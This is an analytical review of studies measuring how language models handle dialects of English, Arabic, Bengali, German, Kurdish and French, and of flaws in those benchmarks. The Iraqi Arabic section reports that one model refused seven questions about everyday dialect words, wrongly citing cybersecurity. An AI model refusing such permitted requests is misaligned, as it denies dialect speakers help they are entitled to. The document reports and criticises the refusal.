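They report accuracy falling by about 20 points, but this figure covers only questions that the model had answered correctly in SAE. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on all the questions and on that subset.

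| Test and model | AAE, all | AAE, first correct in SAE | Singaporean, all | Singaporean, first correct in SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ, Gemma 2B | −3.5 | −13.7 | −4.8 | −16.6 |
| BoolQ, Mistral 7B | −2.8 | −7.9 | −5.6 | −11.8 |
| BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini | −1.8 | −4.8 | −3.1 | −7.6 |
| MMLU, Gemma 2B | +0.1 | −14.9 | 0.0 | −21.5 |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | −1.6 | −7.3 | −2.8 | −10.0 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | −1.8 | −7.4 | −2.8 | −11.2 |

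The largest number in the table comes from a case with no overall loss. Gemma 2B scored 34.1 per cent on MMLU in both SAE and Singaporean English, where guessing among four options would score 25. In Singaporean English, about 850 of its correct answers became wrong, and about as many wrong answers became right. A model that guesses will change many of its answers whenever the wording changes, and every change counts as a loss if we look only at the questions it got right in SAE. Pan and colleagues argue that this subset shows where a model can answer in SAE but not in dialect, but many of Gemma 2B's correct answers in SAE were lucky guesses.

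The figures for all questions better show how well a model serves a speaker. In them, these models scored at most 3.5 points lower in AAE, and at most 1 point lower on SciQ.

Pan and colleagues also applied the grammar rules one at a time to find out which ones do the damage. Three of them stood out:

- Existential "it" replaces "there". GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "How many kcal are there in one gram of ethanol?" but got it wrong when the question read "How many kcal is it".
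- Zero copula drops "be" before a noun phrase, as in "Alpha emission a type of what?"
- "Y'all" replaces "you".

In AAE, Appalachian and Southern English, each of these rules accounted for 64 to 85 per cent of the loss from the whole dialect on questions that contained the relevant construction and that the model had first answered correctly. But existential "it" could apply to only about 5 per cent of the questions, "y'all" to 4 per cent and zero copula to 18 per cent. Multiplying these shares by each rule's average effect gives a combined loss of about 0.4 points, roughly a quarter of the average AAE loss of 1.4 points. Training a model on the three constructions might therefore help with the questions that contain them, but would leave most of the gap in place.

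The calculation assumes that the rules' effects add up, which they may not. On questions where three common Singaporean rules all applied, the drops from each rule alone summed to 1.2 points, but using all three together lowered the score by 2 points.

### Whether rule-made dialect is too odd to count

The main objection to these results is that nobody writes the kind of text Multi-VALUE produces. If that text is garbled, a drop in accuracy measures the effect of the garbling rather than the dialect, and a person might do worse on it too.

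There is good evidence that the program's output is often unnatural. Ziems and colleagues had native speakers judge the rules, and each of the 92 rules with enough examples was right more than 81 per cent of the time. But speakers accepted only 82.7 per cent of whole transformed questions in Chicano English and 66.1 per cent in Indian English, where the program makes more changes per question. More changes mean more chances for an error. If each change is right 95 per cent of the time, a question with eight changes is entirely right only 66 per cent of the time. Only one of the 72 judges spoke urban AAE.

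The program also applies rules where speakers wouldn't. "Y'all" normally addresses more than one person, so "What should y'all use to protect your eyes" is a strange way to word a general science question. *VALUE* (2022), which describes an earlier version of the system, acknowledges that its synthetic AAE contains dialect features in "extremely high concentration".

Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *DialectLLM*, found similar problems in other varieties. They had linguists who are native speakers re-rate the eWAVE features for current use, and the new ratings matched the database only 34 per cent of the time. They also print a passage about roadside restaurants in which Multi-VALUE changed "a good sign that locals eat there" to "a good sign that eats there", dropping the subject, which is a mistake in any dialect. Native speakers of six varieties preferred the paper's own conversations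 to Trans-EnV's about 99 per cent of the time.

In Trans-EnV, the worst damage may be to the questions in learner English, the English of people with another first language. Trans-EnV reports a maximum drop in accuracy of 12.5 per cent for dialects and 46.3 per cent for learner English. In one example, a statement that Joe has twice as many cars as Robert becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert", which no longer clearly states the comparison needed to solve the problem. The larger figure therefore shouldn't count as evidence about dialects.

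However, oddity does not seem to be the main cause of the dialect gap. If it were, rule-made text should lower accuracy more than text by native speakers does. Lin and colleagues compared the two on the same questions by applying Multi-VALUE's AAE rules to ReDial at increasing strength. Accuracy generally fell as the number of AAE features rose, but even at full strength four of the five models lost much less accuracy than they did on the human-written versions, while Phi-3-Mini, the smallest, did worse on the rule-made text.

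The rule-made tests therefore probably don't exaggerate the loss from writing in AAE, at least for larger models. Lin and colleagues conclude that rules leave out much of what makes AAE distinctive, such as phrases and conversational habits. That is plausible, but the human rewriters also changed the register and instructions, and made some mistakes. The loss caused by AAE itself probably lies between the two results. For the models of 2024, that is between 1 or 2 points (Pan and colleagues) and 7 points (ReDial), although the tests used different questions and models.

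Both kinds of test also measure the gap for someone who types every question in dialect, but many dialect speakers will write to a chatbot in standard English at least some of the time. Someone who writes half their questions in AAE would experience about half the measured gap, plus any inconvenience from switching.

### Naming a dialect and understanding it

Oh and colleagues instead tested whether models could recognise varieties of English. They generated conversations between a user and an assistant in nine national varieties: American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. Models had to name the variety or choose the reply that matched it. The best of 17 models were right about 70 per cent of the time on each task. Random guessing among nine labels would score about 11 per cent, or slightly more because a short conversation can be correct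 in several varieties.

Canadian English was especially difficult, and every model identified it less than 40 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 labelled 33 per cent of the Canadian conversations correctly and called 31 per cent American. Qwen3-235B labelled 15 per cent correctly and called 69 per cent American.

Oh and colleagues argue that a model cannot reliably interpret a request if it cannot identify which variety the user speaks. Their example is a shopping assistant that receives an order for red pants. If it mistakes a British customer, who wants underwear, for an American, who would want trousers, it will buy the wrong item.

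But the example doesn't work for the most common mistake with Canadian English, because "pants" means trousers in Canada too. Canadian spelling combines the British "colour" with the American "organize", so a model that knows both varieties can read every word even if it doesn't recognise the combination. This similarity makes Canadian English hard to label but easy to understand. A wrong label causes a misunderstanding only when the two varieties use the same word differently and the meaning isn't clear from context.

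There is also direct evidence that a model's ability to identify a dialect can differ from its ability to perform tasks in that dialect. In Yang's experiments, the models' internal states distinguished AAE from SAE almost perfectly, yet the models still answered AAE questions less accurately. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, found the reverse when they trained a small Gemma model on varieties of English and then on preferences. Its score for telling British, American and generic English apart fell from 59 to 14, while its score for detecting sarcasm in British, Indian and Australian text stayed at 34 and its score for judging sentiment in such text fell only from 85 to 79.

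Oh and colleagues did not test whether models that mislabel a conversation also answer it wrongly, so their results do not establish that mislabelling causes the gaps on ReDial or MMLU. Failing to recognise Canadian English mainly affects a model's output; for example, a Canadian who writes "colour" may get "color" back.

Labelling is easy to improve with training. When Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on conversations from the same system, its accuracy rose from about 30 to 90 per cent on single-turn conversations and from 38.9 to 58.3 per cent on real text from six countries. The improvement on real text shows the model learned something about actual varieties, but the much higher score on synthetic text suggests it also learned patterns specific to the system that generated the conversations. Training a model to name varieties made it 10.6 points worse at choosing replies, although training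 it to choose replies also made it better at naming varieties.

Even a model that identifies a variety perfectly shouldn't necessarily imitate it. Oh and colleagues asked their linguists which grammatical features an assistant should use, and for some varieties the linguists rejected up to 90 per cent of the features listed in eWAVE. None of them wanted an assistant to use "like" as a filler word, for example, though all accepted it in users' speech. In a separate test, native speakers of six varieties compared replies that used only the approved features with replies that imitated users more fully. They preferred the more limited imitation 81 per cent of the time and the fuller imitation 4 per cent of the time. The preference was weaker for Indian English, at 53 per cent to 6. The study covered nine varieties but not AAE, so it remains unclear how AAE speakers would want an assistant to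 reply.

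## Tests of dialects in other languages

The English tests compare varieties that share a spelling system and most of their vocabulary. In Arabic, German, Bengali and Kurdish, a dialect may use different everyday words from the standard and have no agreed spelling. Dialect gaps could be much larger in these languages and are harder to measure.

### An early survey of 281 varieties

*DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) combined existing datasets for 281 varieties in 40 groups of related languages. Its ten tasks ranged from labelling parts of speech to translation. Most of the results come from mBERT and XLM-R, two small models that researchers had to train separately for each task, so the scores are a poor guide to current chatbots.

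Faisal and colleagues expressed each gap as a proportion of the score on a baseline variety, usually the one with the most data in its group:

gap = (baseline score − dialect score) ÷ baseline score

If a model scores 80 on the standard and 60 on the dialect, the gap is 20 ÷ 80, or 25 per cent. If it scores 40 and 20, the difference is still 20 points, but the gap is 50 per cent. The formula stops being useful when the baseline score is close to zero. In one test on recognising names, the gap for Sorbian was −1,163 per cent, meaning the other variety scored more than 12 times as high as the baseline.

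The table shows which group had the widest gap from its baseline on each of four tasks. Parsing means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence.

| Task | Widest gap, model trained on English | Widest gap, model trained on the group's own data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parsing | English varieties, 34% | Arabic, 94% |
| Parts of speech | English varieties, 21% | Arabic, 29% |
| Recognising names | Kurdish, 78% | Kurdish, 92% |
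| Topic of a text | Kurdish, 61% | Latvian, 21% |

The English varieties do badly in the first column partly because the models had trained on Standard English, which gave that baseline an advantage that Standard German or Arabic didn't have. Faisal and colleagues attribute much of the spread in the second column to training data, because some varieties had far more and better data than others.

Northern and Central Kurdish are both partly standardised, so the Kurdish gaps are not between a standard and a non-standard variety in the usual sense. Writers of Northern Kurdish mostly use the Latin alphabet, while writers of Central Kurdish use an Arabic-based one. *Versteasch du mi?*, which has case studies on Kurdish and South Tyrolean German, reports that XLM-R covers only the northern variety. A model trained on English but not on Central Kurdish is bound to do worse on it.

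Portuguese has two competing national standards. The group that includes European and Brazilian Portuguese had the smallest parsing gap, at −0.9 per cent, so its other varieties did slightly better than the baseline. Brazilian Portuguese also had the highest parsing score, 94.4 out of 100. One would expect this when both countries have publishers, schools and a fixed spelling. Telling the varieties apart was much harder. A category for written Portuguese had the lowest score in the dialect identification task (17.4), probably because many sentences are correct in both countries. Parsing tests only grammar, so it would not show whether a model answers a question from Lisbon with Brazilian vocabulary.

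### Dialect words from Mainz

For *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026), Bui, Mager and colleagues digitised a 1966 dictionary of the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany, and asked 12 open models to define 1,851 of its words in Standard German. On average, the models correctly defined 4.2 per cent of the words, and the best model, Llama-3.3 70B, correctly defined 6.3 per cent. The same models correctly defined 86.9 per cent of a sample of English dictionary words.

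Llama-3.3 70B also graded all the definitions, including its own. The researchers checked 100 of its decisions and found that all its rejections were correct, but only 92 per cent of its acceptances were, so the true scores may be slightly lower than reported.

The English test differs from the dialect test in language as well as in dialect. A fairer comparison would be the same test with Standard German words and definitions, but that control is missing. If models defined 80 per cent of those words correctly, working in German would account for about 7 points of the 83-point difference, and the dialect and the choice of words would account for the other 76.

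The choice of words probably matters a good deal. Dialect dictionaries collect words that the standard lacks, and some of these are obscure. "Schwollescheer", for members of a cavalry troop, is unlikely to come up in a question to a chatbot. A second control list of rare Standard German words would separate the effect of dialect from the effect of rarity. Speakers in Mainz should take the test too, since the dialect has been losing its distinctive words and they may not know all of them either.

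Even so, I doubt these controls would remove most of the gap. The list also has ordinary words such as "Schimmes" (hunger) and "Schlobb" (a bow or knot). Showing Llama-3.3 70B the 50 most similarly spelled dictionary entries raised its score only to 9.2 per cent. But the models saw each word alone, and a sentence about skipping lunch would make "Schimmes" much easier to guess. The 4 per cent figure therefore measures knowledge of unusual words, and a model could do far better on a whole question written in the dialect.

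### Understanding Arabic dialects

*DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,135 multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of the MMLU exam. Native or near-native speakers translated the questions by hand into five Arabic dialects, and versions in English and Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) were included for comparison. Across 19 open models with up to 13 billion parameters, average accuracy was 62.8 per cent in English, 51.9 per cent in MSA and 47.7 per cent in the dialects.

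Each overlap figure in the table is the number of distinct words that the dialect and MSA versions share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two versions combined.

| Dialect | Word overlap with MSA | Accuracy | Points below MSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emirati | 0.61 | 49.8% | 2.1 |
| Egyptian | 0.59 | 48.9% | 3.0 |
| Saudi | 0.70 | 48.2% | 3.7 |
| Syrian | 0.51 | 46.6% | 5.3 |
| Moroccan | 0.41 | 45.0% | 6.9 |

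These gaps look smaller than they are, because guessing among four options scores 25 per cent. The models scored 26.9 points above chance in MSA and 20 points above chance in Moroccan, so their margin over chance was about a quarter smaller in Moroccan. Jais-2-70B, a larger Arabic-focused model, scored 70.7 per cent in MSA and 67.2 in the dialects, a drop of only 8 per cent in its margin over chance.

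The translators had instructions to keep Modern Standard Arabic terms where a speaker naturally would, and exam questions contain many technical terms, so everyday requests may produce larger gaps. But about 5 per cent of the translations checked for quality contained inaccuracies, which could account for some of the gap.

The best evidence on the strongest current models is for Iraqi Arabic. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Mizan*, tested 27 systems on new questions by Iraqi writers, including GPT-6 Astra three days after its release. They report that most models scored 14 to 18 points lower on the Iraqi questions than on those in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). GPT-6 Astra scored 84.4 in Iraqi and 100 in MSA.

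Most of that gap comes from an extra test in the Iraqi track rather than from dialect. The MSA score averages two multiple-choice tests, one of comprehension and one of knowledge. The Iraqi score averages the equivalent two tests and a third, in which models extract details such as the reference number and the issuing authority from an official letter. Every system did badly on the letters, which had no MSA version. GPT-6 Astra averaged 84.4 across the three Iraqi tests and scored 53.7 on the letters, so its other two scores must add up to 3 × 84.4 − 53.7, or 199.5 out of 200. On the two multiple-choice tests, its gap between MSA and Iraqi was about a quarter of a point.

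The paper also concludes that developers who specialise in Arabic have really specialised in MSA, but this conclusion has the same problem. Two Arabic-focused models, ALLaM-7B and SILMA-9B, scored about 10 points below the general-purpose Ministral-8B in Iraqi, but they also scored 10 points below it in MSA, so they seem to be weaker models overall. Alseelawi and Aljumaily ran both Arabic-focused models in compressed form, which may have lowered their scores.

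One result does point to a serious dialect problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused seven Iraqi questions that asked for the meaning of everyday words such as *khosh* ("good") and *hassa* ("now"), citing cybersecurity. It refused none of the MSA questions, and none of the other 26 systems refused anything. Fable 5 correctly answered almost all the Iraqi comprehension questions that it didn't refuse, so a safety filter can block a dialect that the model understands.

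The results suggest that the best models now understand short, clear questions in Iraqi Arabic about as well as in MSA. However, each Iraqi test had only 50 questions, so small gaps could go unnoticed, and many of the strongest models already scored at the top of the scale.

### Producing an Arabic dialect on request

Models have had more trouble writing dialect than reading it. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) tested how well nine models could answer in eight Arabic dialects. Each answer's score was the probability that it was in dialect multiplied by the probability that the dialect was from the right country. When the requests were in English, only GPT-4o scored above 13 per cent, and only for half the dialects. Most failures were answers in Modern Standard Arabic. When models did use dialect, human judges saw no clear loss of fluency, so the models seemed able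 to write dialect but rarely did so.

The problem has since become smaller for some models and dialects. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) had models translate English travel phrases into Arabic. They scored 100 Egyptian translations from each of four models by hand, separately for meaning and for how Egyptian the wording was.

| Model | Meaning (out of 100) | Egyptian wording (out of 100) |
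| --- | --- | --- |
| Jais-2-70B | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Command-R (2024) | 93.4 | 86.8 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 93.0 | 36.4 |

All four models conveyed the meaning about equally well, but EuroLLM often did so in the wrong variety. A single score combining meaning and variety would have made it look like a poor translator. Egyptian is one of the easier dialects. GPT-4.1-mini scored 52 for Egyptian and 36 for Tunisian on an automatic measure of how many short letter sequences a translation shares with a human one. Jon and colleagues warn that the models may have seen the test phrases in training, which would inflate all these results.

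In both studies, models also scored higher when translating from dialect into English than the reverse. This suggests that models understand dialect better than they write it, but it is weaker evidence than their many answers in MSA. English has a fixed spelling, so a correct translation into English is more likely to match the reference translation.

### Nine dialects of Bengali

*Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (Sami, Sumit and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models with questions in dialect but had them answer in standard Bengali, so their ability to write dialect did not affect the results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 400 questions in standard Bengali from topics and templates chosen by the researchers, and native speakers corrected or wrote the versions in nine dialects. A judge model then compared each model's answer to the dialect question with its answer to the standard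 one, and people checked cases where its judgment was uncertain. A score of 10 meant that the answer to the dialect question was no worse.

The average score was 7.68 for Tangail, a dialect close to the standard, and 5.44 for Chittagong, a dialect much further from it. Scores were lowest on questions about the meaning of a term, at 5.68, compared with 7.60 on factual questions. Answering a definition question depends on recognising one word, so this fits the poor results for isolated words in Mainz.

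The score measures how closely a model's answers to the two versions match, so 7.68 doesn't mean that a model lost 23 per cent of its accuracy. A model can score 10 by giving the same wrong answer to both versions, and it can score less by giving two good answers that differ in detail. Asking the same standard question twice would show how far scores fall below 10 without a change of dialect.

The scoring rules may also have exaggerated some of the worst results. Refusals and answers mainly in another script scored zero on everything. The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.20 for Chittagong, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 5.12, although the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored 8.32. A model that understood the questions but tended to answer in English could get such low scores.

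### The pull of a related standard

In South Tyrol, a province in northern Italy, about 300,000 people mainly speak Bavarian dialects of German. They learn Standard German at school but often write messages in dialect, such as "Versteasch du mi?" for "Verstehst du mich?" ("Do you understand me?"). Because the dialects have no official spelling, writers borrow conventions from Standard German. Models are trained on far more Standard German than dialect, so they also tend towards the standard.

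This pull toward the standard language helps a model read dialect, since it can often work out an unfamiliar word from the nearest standard one. But it misleads the model when the two words look alike and mean different things. In Iraqi Arabic, for example, *hwaya* means "many", while the similar Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) word *hiwaya* means "hobby". When a model writes, the pull makes it produce either standard text or what Alseelawi and Aljumaily call "fusha in disguise", which is fluent MSA with a few dialect words added.

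Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, found no sign that five open models convert dialect into the standard internally. They compared the models' hidden states on matching sentences in MSA and 25 dialects. If MSA were the models' internal reference point, sentences in the other varieties should have resembled it unusually often. But no variety accounted for much more than an equal share of the resemblances (1/26, or about 4 per cent). The dialects overlapped heavily with one another as well as with MSA.

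The models were small or fairly old, so newer ones could differ. Overlap may also do harm even when no variety is dominant. Sallouh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which separating a model's representations of dialect from those of Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) improved its writing in dialect. They suggest that the preference for MSA could instead come from post-training, or from MSA's consistent spelling or share of the training text.

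Even a variety that is not a national language could draw speakers away from their own. Southern Kurdish shares an Arabic-based script with Central Kurdish, which has official status in Iraq and far more digital text. Neither Google nor Microsoft offers translation for Southern Kurdish, so a developer might adapt tools made for Central Kurdish. *Versteasch du mi?* warns that some speakers would then move towards Central Kurdish online. Others might stop using Kurdish online and use Persian or Arabic, which most Southern Kurdish speakers under 50 already know. This is a forecast, and the paper has no data on how people would respond.

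### Marking answers without a fixed spelling

A test of dialect writing needs a correct answer to compare with, but a dialect may have several correct answers. If every word has two equally common spellings, a model that writes the dialect perfectly will match, on average, half the words in the answer key and only one in 32 five-word sentences.

Bui and colleagues also reversed the Mainz test, asking models for the dialect word that fitted a definition. They counted only exact matches with the dictionary, although even the name of the dialect has two spellings, "Meenzerisch" and "Määnzerisch". The average score was 0.56 per cent. Spelling is unlikely to be the main reason for the low score, because even if the marking rejected three out of every four correct words, the true score would be only about 2 per cent.

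Automatic measures can underrate translations into Arabic dialects. Jon and colleagues scored GPT-4.1-mini's translations into Egyptian Arabic with BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference. The translations scored only 23.6 out of 100, yet human judges gave a sample of them 96 for meaning. COMET, which uses a trained model, was a less reliable measure because it mostly gave higher scores to translations in Modern Standard Arabic, even when the task was to write dialect.

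Using language models as judges of translations helps, but their scores still differ from human ones. In Bengali dialects, people may write *bhala lage na* ("doesn't feel good") as three words or one, which makes scores based on whole words unreliable. Sami and colleagues prompted their judges to ignore such differences. The judges still gave 6 and 7 out of 10 to a translation that a native speaker gave 10, because it spelled the word for "one" differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human scores, the better judge reached 0.51, while BLEU, which is based on whole words, reached 0.07.

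Testers can avoid the problem by asking for output in the standard, as Sami and colleagues did. A South Tyrolean project turns dialect speech into Standard German text, so errors can also be counted in the normal way. Further training reduced its word error rate from 56 to 12 per cent. Output in the standard covers much of what people want, since German dialect speakers in one survey cared more about technology that understands dialect than technology that produces it. For output in dialect, separate human scores for meaning and wording seem the best option so far.

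### Where the gap is widest

There is good evidence that the gap grows with distance from the standard. In Altakrori and colleagues' test, Moroccan has the least overlap with MSA and the largest gap, followed by Syrian on both measures. The Bengali results for Tangail and Chittagong follow the same pattern. In Faisal and colleagues' translation test, the Jessore dialect, one of those from which standard Bengali developed, scored highest among the Bengali dialects.

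One exception to the pattern is Saudi Arabic, which overlaps most with Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) but has only the third-smallest gap. A dialect's measured distance from MSA also depends on the texts compared. An earlier comparison based on travel phrases placed Saudi Arabic much further from MSA and Moroccan Arabic closer to it.

It is harder to tell whether models do worse on a dialect because it is seldom written, since the dialects furthest from the standard often have little text too. Emirati offers a partial test. There is presumably much less Emirati text than Egyptian, because Egypt has far more people, yet the gap is smaller for Emirati. This suggests that distance from MSA explains the gap, although the translators may have kept the Emirati questions closer to MSA. In one answer, the Egyptian, Saudi and Syrian versions use the everyday word *bas* for "only", while the Emirati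 version keeps the formal *faqat*.

Dialects can have little digital text even when their standard language has plenty. OPUS, a large collection of translated texts, has 156,237 words in its biggest resource for Bavarian, a group of dialects with about 15 million speakers. It has 122 words of Palatine German, which has 400,000 speakers. The words in the Mainz test are both unlike Standard German and rarely written, so the test cannot show which of these explains the result.

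Models also do worse in a dialect when they are weak in the whole language. Qwen3-4B and Jais-2-70B both lost about 3.5 points when the questions changed from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) to dialect. But Qwen3-4B scored only 6.2 points above chance in MSA, so it lost more than half of its margin above chance, while Jais-2-70B lost 8 per cent of its margin.

For such models, the language can matter more than the dialect. Altakrori and colleagues translated the dialect questions into English with Google Translate, which raised average accuracy by 5.6 points. Most of the improvement came from Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, which gained 27 and 18 points. Translating the questions into MSA via English raised the average by only 0.3 points. With Mistral-7B, accuracy for a Moroccan user would be about 25 points lower in MSA than in English, and another 4 points lower in Moroccan.

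## Whether the amount of training text explains the gap

The simplest explanation of the dialect gap is that models do worse on varieties with less training text. If so, models should do better on varieties with more text, and adding training text in a dialect should improve their results on it.

A dialect with a small share of the training text can still have a large amount of it. The corrected count for C4 suggests a share of about 0.03 per cent for AAE. At that share, the 5.9 trillion tokens that Olmo 3 trained on would include about 1.8 billion tokens of AAE. Few dialects of smaller languages could supply that much, so a share that is tolerable for AAE could be a severe shortage for one of them.

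### English tweets from 927 places

In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) measured how well two older model families predict English from around the world. They collected tweets from within 25 kilometres of 927 airports in 130 countries. To stop differences in subject matter from distorting the results, they built every sample from one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "money" and "school". This gave 86,186 samples of about 3,900 words each.

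The table shows average perplexity for the largest model tested in each of two families, Facebook's OPT and the multilingual BLOOM. Values are in standard deviations from the overall average, and a negative value means the tweets were easier than average for the model to predict.

| Country | OPT | BLOOM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Ireland | −0.61 | −0.73 |
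| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| New Zealand | −0.20 | −0.46 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Pakistan | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

The two model families were trained on different text, but their scores correlate in the upper 0.80s, except for those of the smallest BLOOM model. The pattern is also stable over time. Dunn and colleagues split the tweets from 153 well-covered places into two periods and found a significant difference in only a handful of places.

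Perplexity had no clear relation to a country's population or income per person, or to the amount of international air travel through a city. Dunn and colleagues conclude that social and economic factors cannot fully explain the skew. The amount of training text could still explain it, because none of these factors measures training text. South Asia's small share of Dunn and Adams's web corpus shows that a large population does not guarantee a large amount of text. This explanation would be doubtful if India had supplied a large part of the training data and its tweets were still hard to predict, but nobody knows how much India supplied to either model family.

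The amount of training text explains the results less well for smaller English-speaking countries. Ireland has about a fifth of Australia's population and presumably less text online, yet both models predict Irish tweets better than Australian ones. New Zealand must produce far less English than India, but its tweets score more than a standard deviation lower, where a lower score means better prediction. A model probably predicts New Zealand English well because it resembles the British and American English that fill the corpus. If so, how well a model predicts a variety depends only partly on the amount of training text in that variety.

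Some of the skew may have little to do with dialect. Tweets from Manila contain local names that rarely appear in a model's training text, and Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity cannot separate unfamiliar language from unfamiliar places. Some Indian tweets counted as English may include Hindi words. Indian cities differed from one another much more than British ones (a standard deviation of 1.29 against 0.19), which is consistent with people mixing languages more in some cities than in others.

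### What predicts the size of the gap

Similarity to the standard is a better predictor of how well systems handle a dialect than wealth or population. Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, tested translation systems on 30 dialects and speech recognition systems on 33. They correlated each dialect's results, relative to the best or standard variety of its language, with facts about the dialect and its speakers. In the table, a positive number always means that dialects with more of the factor tended to have better results.

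| Factor | Translation into the dialect | Translation into English | Speech recognition, multilingual systems | Speech recognition, single-language systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Population | 0.04 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Income per person | 0.16 | 0.31 | −0.44 | −0.16 |

All four correlations for shared vocabulary are significant. Its correlation with translation into English is 0.69, so it accounts for about half of the variation there (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Income per person does not work as a general predictor, because higher income went with significantly better translation into English but significantly worse speech recognition.

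Distance and the amount of text could both explain the gap, even though this evidence seems to favor distance. Kantharuban and colleagues suggest that distance matters because the systems had almost no dialect data. A system trained without any data from a dialect can only use what the dialect shares with the standard. With plenty of text in the dialect, distance might matter much less.

I am less convinced by the paper's claim that more general training data makes the gap worse. It reports that better systems often had wider gaps. For example, two translation systems each scored about the same on two Mandarin varieties, while Google's, which handled Mandarin better overall, showed a significant difference between them. But these systems differ in design as well as in data, and a poor system can have a small gap because it does badly on everything.

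Adding standard text may improve a system for dialect speakers even as it widens the gap. Suppose the extra text raises the system's score from 60 to 75 on the standard and from 50 to 57 on the dialect. The gap then grows from 10 points to 18.

Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, tried two predictors that come from the model itself. Tokenization parity is the number of tokens in a sentence divided by the number in its English version. Information parity is the model's total loss on the English version divided by its total loss on the sentence. If those losses are 60 and 80 nats, information parity is 0.75. A higher figure should mean that the model handles the language better.

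Both measures correlated strongly with scores on some tasks. When models had to copy an answer from a passage, scores fell as sentences needed more tokens, with a correlation of −0.94 for mBERT and −0.83 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5. Information parity was the better predictor of Phi-3.5's scores on classifying a text's topic, with a correlation of 0.81. In identifying dialects, mBERT and Phi-3.5 did better on varieties that needed more tokens. Kanjirangat and colleagues suggest that small fragments preserve the spelling differences that distinguish dialects.

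These figures, though, reflect differences between languages more than differences between dialects. The topic test compared whole languages, from Dutch to Odia. The passage test covered 24 varieties of only five languages, and scores differed far more between languages than within them. mBERT scored between 72 and 77 on all eleven varieties of English and about 10 on both varieties of Korean. Korean alone could account for much of the −0.94. Kanjirangat and colleagues also took their parity scores from a set of translated sentences with a single version of English, so the measure presumably could not distinguish Kenyan English from Irish English.

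Even a perfect information parity score would not show what causes the gap, because a model's loss on a dialect depends both on how much of the dialect its training text contains and on how much the dialect resembles the standard.

### Adding dialect text to a finished model

Continued training is a more direct test. Researchers take a pretrained model and keep training it to predict the next token, now on text in the dialect. A version called LoRA uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones.

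Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) used LoRA to train each of nine models on 30 million tokens of Québec French in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* The formal training text came from literature, Wikipedia and a newspaper, and the informal text came from forums, online comments and interviews. Their main test has 4,633 regional expressions, each with ten possible definitions. A matching test uses expressions from standard French. The table shows six of the nine models.

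| Model | Québec expressions, starting score | Change after formal text | Change after informal text | Standard French expressions, change after informal text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CroissantLLM 1.35B | 27.5 | +8.2 | +0.7 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30.2 | +1.5 | −3.4 | +4.2 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 33.0 | +0.1 | −6.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.7 | +1.5 | −3.8 | +6.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 35.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 | +5.7 |
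| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.1 | −2.2 | −7.8 | +6.5 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that weaker models benefit most, but this conclusion depends heavily on CroissantLLM, since the other eight models' scores changed by only −2.2 to +1.5 points after training on formal text. CroissantLLM is also the only one built specifically for French and English. It may have learned the regional expressions easily because it already handled standard French well, rather than because it started from a low score.

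The results for informal text are harder to explain by the amount of training text alone. Training on thirty million tokens from Québec forums and comments made eight of the nine models worse at Québec expressions and all nine better at standard French ones. This is probably because the test and the forums contain different kinds of Québec French. The test expressions come from published collections, and Khan and colleagues suspect that many are traditional phrases found mainly in older books. When they removed literature from the full training mix, CroissantLLM's score fell from 33.7 to 28.3. Removing Wikipedia, which supplied twice as much text, made no difference. Training on forums might well help a model understand a young Montrealer, but this test would not detect the improvement.

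Changing the amount of Québec text had almost no effect. With an even mix of formal and informal text, CroissantLLM scored 33.7 after 30 million tokens and 33.8 after 60 million. It also scored 33.7 when standard French replaced half of the 30 million, leaving 15 million tokens of Québec text. But LoRA makes only small changes to a model, as Khan and colleagues point out, so it may have limited how much the models could learn from extra text.

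CroissantLLM's score on a yes-or-no reading comprehension test fell from 56.2 to 37.7 after training on formal Québec text. The test has only 178 questions, half with the answer "yes", and its score averages the results for the "yes" and "no" questions in a way that gives 33.3 to a model that always answers "yes". The drop therefore suggests that the model had started giving nearly the same answer to every question. It had little comprehension to lose, since its original score wasn't much better than guessing. Replacing half the Québec text with standard French brought the score back up to 50.1.

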